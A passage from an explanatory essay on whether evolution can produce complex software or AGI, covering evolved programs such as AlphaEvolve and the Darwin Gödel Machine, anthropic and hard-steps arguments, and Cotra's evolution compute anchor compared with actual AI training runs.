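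The condition of no human help is the hardest to meet. People chose the three-part structure, the operations, the maximum length and the tasks, and they wrote the loop that feeds in the examples. Afterwards they tuned the best program's constants by random search, and sometimes had to rewrite a line by hand first. The evolved code itself could not contain loops or call other functions, which most software needs to do. The result is a real exception to the claim that nothing complex evolves from scratch, but it is still far from evolving software such as a word processor.

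### Language models as a source of variation

Evolution depends on which variants arise as well as on which survive. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* makes this point about biologist Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, simple branching figures that evolve on a computer. In program code, most random changes do nothing or break the program. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human-written code, so its changes are much more likely to make sense.

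Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that makes use of this. The user provides a starting program and an evaluator, a piece of code that scores candidates. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of programs, along with other programs as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt, usually with their scores and instructions from the user.
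3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. Promising programs go into the archive, where they can become parents.

AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code, while its predecessor, FunSearch, handled up to 20. It also needs thousands of proposals from a language model rather than the millions FunSearch needed. AutoML-Zero went through 10^13 candidates, though its tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Because AlphaEvolve tests so few candidates, it can spend around 100 hours of computing time scoring each one.

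AlphaEvolve's results are well beyond an hour's work. One program it evolved found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. This was the first improvement in this setting on a method from 1969, which needs 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.

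*CodeEvolve* (2025, revised March 2026), an open-source successor to AlphaEvolve, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. It also beats two other open systems on six of nine problems with the same budget. These comparisons suggest that the method works outside Google, but they cover the same sort of task, in which a computer can score every answer.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, applies the loop to the program that does the editing. It starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and code that lets it read and edit files and run commands. The agent proposes changes to its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks. The system keeps an archive of working versions, including some mediocre ones, because these may lead to better descendants.

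Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model stayed the same throughout, and the changes that helped included better editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

Neither AlphaEvolve nor the Darwin Gödel Machine meets Yampolskiy's other two conditions. AlphaEvolve's starting program can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number, but the system doesn't really start from scratch, because it uses a model trained on human code. People also do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize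 Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, a programmer supplies expert instructions, starting code and an evaluator.

In AlphaEvolve, AI that falls short of AGI provides the variation, and people still write most of the fitness function. This is almost the reverse of Yampolskiy's forecast that AGI would supply the fitness function. His forecast is correct in one small respect, because users can ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity.

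When Novikov and colleagues removed the evolutionary loop from AlphaEvolve, its results got worse, so repeated selection does contribute something. But they also found that better language models gave better results, and language models can now write substantial programs without any evolutionary loop. These systems are good evidence that selection can improve the output of an intelligent programmer, but weak evidence that random mutation and selection could replace the programmer.

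### Clune's case and evolved neural networks

Optimists about evolution need not expect it to write ordinary software. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, contrasts the "manual AI approach", in which researchers discover the components of intelligence and combine them, with algorithms that would generate AI themselves. He observes that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning. Image-recognition programs, for example, once relied on visual features that researchers designed, but now learn their own.

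Clune thinks the same could happen to the rest of the design process. An AI-generating algorithm would search for neural network architectures and learning algorithms while producing a growing range of environments to learn in. He cites evolution on Earth as a simple process that produced general intelligence, though his proposal does not require copying it faithfully. He argues that either approach could succeed first and that researchers had neglected his.

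AutoML-Zero supports the part about learning algorithms, at least on a small scale. The historical trend is weaker support for evolution in particular, because most of the learned features came from gradient descent, which calculates how to change each of a network's weights to reduce its errors. People also designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped develop, is a compromise that uses a manually developed model inside an evolutionary search.

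Yampolskiy left room for this kind of optimism when he called neuroevolution a strong possibility for creating AGI. Recent work on evolution strategies provides a test. An evolution strategy makes many slightly different copies of a network by adding random noise to its weights, scores each copy, and moves the original towards the copies that did well. In a common form, the update is

new weights = old weights + a × average of (score × noise)

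Here a sets the step size, and the scores are relative to the average, so copies that score below average push the weights in the opposite direction. The method needs only the scores, whereas gradient descent has to trace how every weight affects the result.

Many researchers doubted that evolution strategies could work with billions of weights, since random noise can explore only a tiny fraction of the possible directions. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues used the method to fine-tune language models with up to several billion weights, with only 30 copies of the model in each round. It outperformed standard reinforcement learning methods on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target.

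These models had already learned from human text by gradient descent, so evolution only had to adjust abilities that were largely in place. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues used evolution to train a small language model from random weights. They made very large populations practical by using forms of noise that require less computation.

The results support Yampolskiy's exception for neural networks, but they do not yet make neuroevolution a likely route to AGI. The model that started from random weights was tiny by current standards, and its fitness function measured how well it predicted human text. On problems like this, an evolution strategy uses many trials to estimate roughly what gradient descent can calculate directly, so its advantage is greatest where nobody can calculate a gradient.

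### Intelligent design and the paper's reception

Some of the paper's most enthusiastic readers were interested in biology. Supporters of intelligent design hold that living things show evidence of a designer, and several took the failure to evolve software as support. A Brazilian blog critical of Darwinism reposted the details of Yampolskiy's article in January 2019. On the Peaceful Science forum, a supporter who works in software offered this argument:

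1. The genetic code is a digital code.
2. Genetic programming shows that highly functional digital codes cannot evolve.
3. The genetic code is highly functional.
4. Therefore the genetic code did not evolve.

The second premise is false as a general claim, because Avida's programs are digital code and evolved new functions. The failures of particular algorithms, with particular rewards and limited computing power, don't show that no digital code can evolve. Another participant in the discussion of Yampolskiy's paper suggested that these failures might instead show that computer code is a poor analogy for DNA.

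The 2020 Mind Matters article *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* is more cautious. It mostly summarises the paper and concludes that replicating evolution is no shortcut to human-like AI, which is close to Yampolskiy's view. But it adds that success might depend on whether Darwinian theory is the final account of evolution, and cites a magazine article about how biologists are revising the theory. These revisions do not suggest that natural selection cannot produce complex organisms.

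Yampolskiy gave these readers some encouragement by listing a flawed Darwinian algorithm among his possible explanations, though only as a last resort. He also quotes his earlier view that nobody should fully accept a scientific theory until a computer can simulate it. By that standard, a theory's status could depend on how fast the available computers are. Biologists accept evolution because of fossils, genome comparisons, and direct observation of changing populations, none of which requires simulating life's whole history.

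A failed simulation counts against a theory only to the extent that the simulation should have worked if the theory were true. Mahoney's estimate for the biosphere is 10^48 copy operations, about 35 orders of magnitude more than the number of candidates in a large AutoML-Zero run. Even if Darwin's theory is correct, nobody should expect a search that small to produce anything like an organism.

The forum critic who raised the problem of fitness functions also objected that the paper's calculations treat evolution as a search through an enormous number of possibilities, although physics and chemistry restrict which possibilities arise and how they relate to one another. This objection is sound. The critic's complaint that Yampolskiy borrowed Shulman and Bostrom's numbers without their caveats is only partly fair, because Yampolskiy does quote their warning that the result depends on how much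 computation clever search could save, and their point that intelligent life may have needed extraordinary luck.

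## Whether evolution's success tells engineers what to expect

Both of Shulman and Bostrom's arguments depend on the premise that human intelligence was not hard to evolve. The obvious evidence for this premise, that intelligence evolved on Earth, is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Anyone who considers the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, and would have the same evidence even if evolution had failed to produce it almost everywhere else.

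In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extraordinarily hard to evolve, we would expect to find no animals with it, so the existence of bats is evidence that it isn't. Intelligence is different because observers will always find it in their own history, however rarely it evolves.

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two extreme hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, only one in 10^1000 such planets does. In both cases, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced it.

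### What one's own existence shows

Philosophers disagree about whether one's own existence can favour either hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading views with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Each person knows this, learns that their own room is one of the first ten, and must then judge how the coin fell.

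Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in some group, called the "reference class". Before they see their room numbers, heads and tails are equally likely. Heads would put everyone in the first ten rooms, while tails would put only 1% of people there, so a room number of ten or lower makes heads 100 times as likely as tails.

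According to the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), people should also favour hypotheses under which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so it starts out 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that one's room number is low then cancels this advantage, since ten people would be in those rooms either way.

| Assumption | Chance of heads before seeing the room number | Chance of heads after seeing a number from 1 to 10 |
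|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The same reasoning applies to planets. Non-hard Intelligence predicts about 10^1000 times as many civilisations as Hard Intelligence, so SIA makes it 10^1000 times as likely if the two were equally likely beforehand. Biological evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a factor of a trillion trillion would reduce that ratio only to 10^976. SIA therefore nearly rules out Hard Intelligence, though it does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because people observe that intelligence arrived late on Earth and see no aliens.

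SIA supports this conclusion with almost no evidence from biology, which is a good reason for suspicion. It also implies that anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, their existence favours neither hypothesis, so the question depends on other evidence.

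### Clever animals

Some of that evidence comes from animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also use tools. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, can recognise themselves in mirrors.

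Human observers could have existed without any of these animals, so the selection effect does not explain why they are clever. The animals are therefore good evidence that complex learning and tool use can evolve without extraordinary luck, at least from that worm.

Shulman and Bostrom point out three gaps in this evidence. First, animal brains may work in ways that evolution could not extend to human-level intelligence, much as a chess program cannot easily learn other tasks. Second, the common ancestor may itself have been lucky. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use light-sensitive proteins already present in the ancestor, and the kind of nervous system these animals share goes back to the same ancestor. Third, no other animal has reached human level, though this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because humans have taken over the niche and all other hominids are extinct.

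Recent brain research helps with the second gap. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a long dispute about whether birds and mammals inherited the same complex structures in the pallium, the region that forms the neocortex in mammals. Biologists who compared the circuits of adult animals reached different conclusions from those who compared embryos. Two studies published in February 2025 compared individual cells, identifying each cell's type by its active genes.

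One of the two studies found that birds, reptiles and mammals build circuits with similar functions at different times in development and in different parts of the brain. University of the Basque Country's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals* (2025) reports its conclusion that these complex circuits evolved independently. The other study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025), found that birds share with reptiles and mammals most types of inhibitory neuron, which damp the activity of other cells. Complex brains therefore seem to have evolved at least twice, partly from the same components. That makes it less likely that the difficult part had already happened in the common ancestor of birds and mammals, but evolving the shared components could still have required luck.

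### Hard steps

The time intelligence took to evolve provides different evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in about 1.1 billion years. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence had taken roughly as long to evolve as the planet's habitable period, although he saw no connection between the two. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, people should find themselves on a younger planet. If it usually took far longer, most planets would become uninhabitable before it evolved, and on the few where it did evolve, it would tend to appear late. Carter preferred the second explanation, which implies that intelligence is rare.

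The same reasoning limits how many lucky events evolution needed. A hard step is an evolutionary innovation whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compared such steps to locks. Suppose someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. If we hear only about successes, a typical set of times might be 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours.

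The two easy locks still stand out, but the other three look equally hard. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would look no harder than those three. The time left over at the end also tends to be about as long as a hard lock takes.

The mathematics is short. When a step's expected wait is much longer than the time available, the chance that it has happened by time t is roughly proportional to t. For n such steps in sequence, the chance is roughly proportional to t^n. Let t0 be the whole habitable period and te the time at which intelligence appeared on Earth. Of the planets where intelligence evolves before t0, the share where it evolves by te is

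(te/t0)^n

The difficulty of each step cancels out. With te = 4.5 billion years, t0 = 5.6 billion years and seven hard steps, the result is about 0.22.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | about 3 in 10 billion |

The timing is therefore quite compatible with seven hard steps, but not with a hundred. The result depends somewhat on how long the Earth stays habitable. If it does so for another 1.9 billion years, the top of the range in recent models, the figure for seven steps falls below 9%.

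The timing of the hard steps matters for the evolution anchor. Cotra's count of 10^41 FLOP begins with the first neurons, and engineers do not need to repeat the origin of life or of complex cells. Hard steps should typically be hundreds of millions of years apart, but humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only about six million years ago, so it is very unlikely that two hard steps have occurred since then. One is possible, particularly if earlier animals had long been ready for it.

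The model limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. Suppose evolving a brain design that could reach human level was a hard step with a 1% chance of success on a planet like Earth. Engineers who repeated the process would need about a hundred attempts on average, which would raise the anchor to 10^43 FLOP. If the chance was one in 10^1000, the anchor would be useless as a limit, yet the history of life on Earth would look much the same.

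Ege Erdil raised this problem in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, a question on the forum LessWrong. The required computation might grow more slowly than the number of planets needed for one success, but nobody knows that number, and in an infinite universe it could be arbitrarily large.

Timing can also fail to reveal bad luck that happens quickly. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve easily but that the first kind to appear occupies every niche. If only a rare kind can develop into a human brain, most planets end up with a kind that can't. The successful planets would show no sign of this, because nothing on them took unusually long.

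Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, suggest that there may have been no hard steps. They consider five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason to think these were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. But earlier or later successes may have died out without leaving recognisable traces, or the first success may have prevented others by using up the available space and food.

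The ancestor of plants and algae turned a free-living photosynthetic bacterium into part of itself. Around 100 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* independently did something very similar. Until biologists recognised this, they widely believed that no other complex cell had done it. Only three such species of amoeba are known. If they had lived a billion years ago and died out, nobody today could tell that the change had happened more than once.

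Carter found no reason for the delay, but Mills and colleagues also propose that the early Earth was unsuitable for complex life and that slow environmental changes made each stage possible in turn. If so, people arrived late because suitable conditions did. That would help the case for the evolution anchor, since a computer does not have to wait for oxygen to build up in the atmosphere. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and an account of how a step could have been easy is not evidence that it was. But their account weakens Carter's inference from late arrival to rarity.

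### From evolution to engineers

Even if intelligence was easy to evolve, engineers may not find it easy to build. Shulman treats evolution's success as an upper limit on the difficulty because he thinks people can search more intelligently. He notes that fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission are hard for evolution but relatively easy for modern civilisation. Evolution has enormous populations and a great deal of time, but people have theories and can plan ahead, which probably helps more with some problems than with others.

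The limit applies only if engineers know where to search, so Jennifer Lin's objection about specifying a space of designs matters here. A space that is too narrow may leave out every design that works, while searching one that is too broad may take more computing power than evolution used. *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, written by Lin in April 2022, also questions whether the AI architectures of the time could be scaled up to AGI.

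One reader replied that the disagreement was mostly about intuitions. According to this reader, Lin put the chance that the brain relies on a special design that such a search would miss at about 50%, and Cotra put it at 10%. The reader considered even 5% generous, given the progress of AI and what is known about the brain. Evolution's success cannot settle this, because it shows only that a suitable search space exists, not that engineers can describe it.

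Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warnings about AI, objected that engineers would not follow biology's route. As the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Yudkowsky expected a new approach to make the calculations irrelevant, much as people could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* also predicts that people will design the learning algorithm themselves and leave only details, such as the number of layers, to automated search.

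Defenders of the anchor can accept all this if they use it only as an upper limit, since a better route would mean that AGI needs less computation. The disadvantages of intelligence often outweigh its benefits, so it is a weak argument, though some make it, that bees and mice would have evolved general intelligence if it needed far less computation than Cotra supposed.

### The anchor and actual training runs

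AI developers have provided a more direct test. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user backslashN adds that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the initial training. Another user replies that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

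The evolution anchor is at least 10^15 times larger than the compute used to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. But the anchor is based on 2020 algorithms, and later algorithms need less compute for the same result. Estimates of the improvement range from about threefold a year, the figure Alexander uses, to about sixfold, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Over six years, that comes to a factor of 700 to 47,000. With 2020 algorithms, the same model would therefore have needed at most about 5 × 10^30 FLOP, still more than ten orders of magnitude below the anchor.

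Today's leading models can solve difficult scientific problems and write large programs. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, well above Yampolskiy's one-hour threshold for non-trivial software. This doesn't prove that AGI will take as little computation, but anyone who expects it to require 10^41 FLOP has to believe that the missing abilities will take over ten billion times as much computation as all the abilities achieved so far.

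The comparison is not entirely fair to evolution, because language models learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved. The models may therefore acquire from that text results that evolution had to produce from scratch. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, provide some evidence of how much the text matters. They trained small models with different combinations of public data and training methods from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models.

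These experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, and none of them shows how well a model would do without human writing, so they support the objection only indirectly. Even if the objection is correct, it mainly supports 10^41 FLOP as an estimate of the compute needed to produce intelligence from nothing. Engineers already have human writing, so they do not need to repeat that computation.

### Why Cotra's dates were too late

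Cotra's forecast put the most likely arrival of transformative AI around the 2050s, which Alexander no longer considers plausible. He finds that she was roughly right about spending and the price of computing, and that her main mistake was assuming algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work on it as directly. Frontier AI was a hard task, and later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements.

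Effective computation, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over a decade, the faster rate would increase it by about ten orders of magnitude instead of five and a half. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model, with a median date of 2043 for AGI. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into it in 2025, the median moved to 2030.

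The forecast dates depend little on evolution. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so a forecast based only on the human brain, with tasks lasting hours to days, gives almost the same dates. The late dates are therefore evidence against Cotra's growth rates, not against her estimate of evolution's computation. The growth rates also affect when that much computation might become available. Training the most advanced AI of 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP, 18 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. Effective computation would reach the anchor in the late 2030s if it kept growing 10.7-fold a year, or in the early 2050s if it grew 3.6-fold a year. Both dates assume that growth never slows, but spending cannot keep multiplying indefinitely.

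Alexander credits Yudkowsky with expecting AGI sooner than Cotra did, but observes that the new approach Yudkowsky predicted has not appeared. Instead, deep learning progressed faster than Cotra had assumed. Yudkowsky's emphasis on ideas over computing power has held up better. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that much of the recent improvement in AI has come from better algorithms and not only from more computing.
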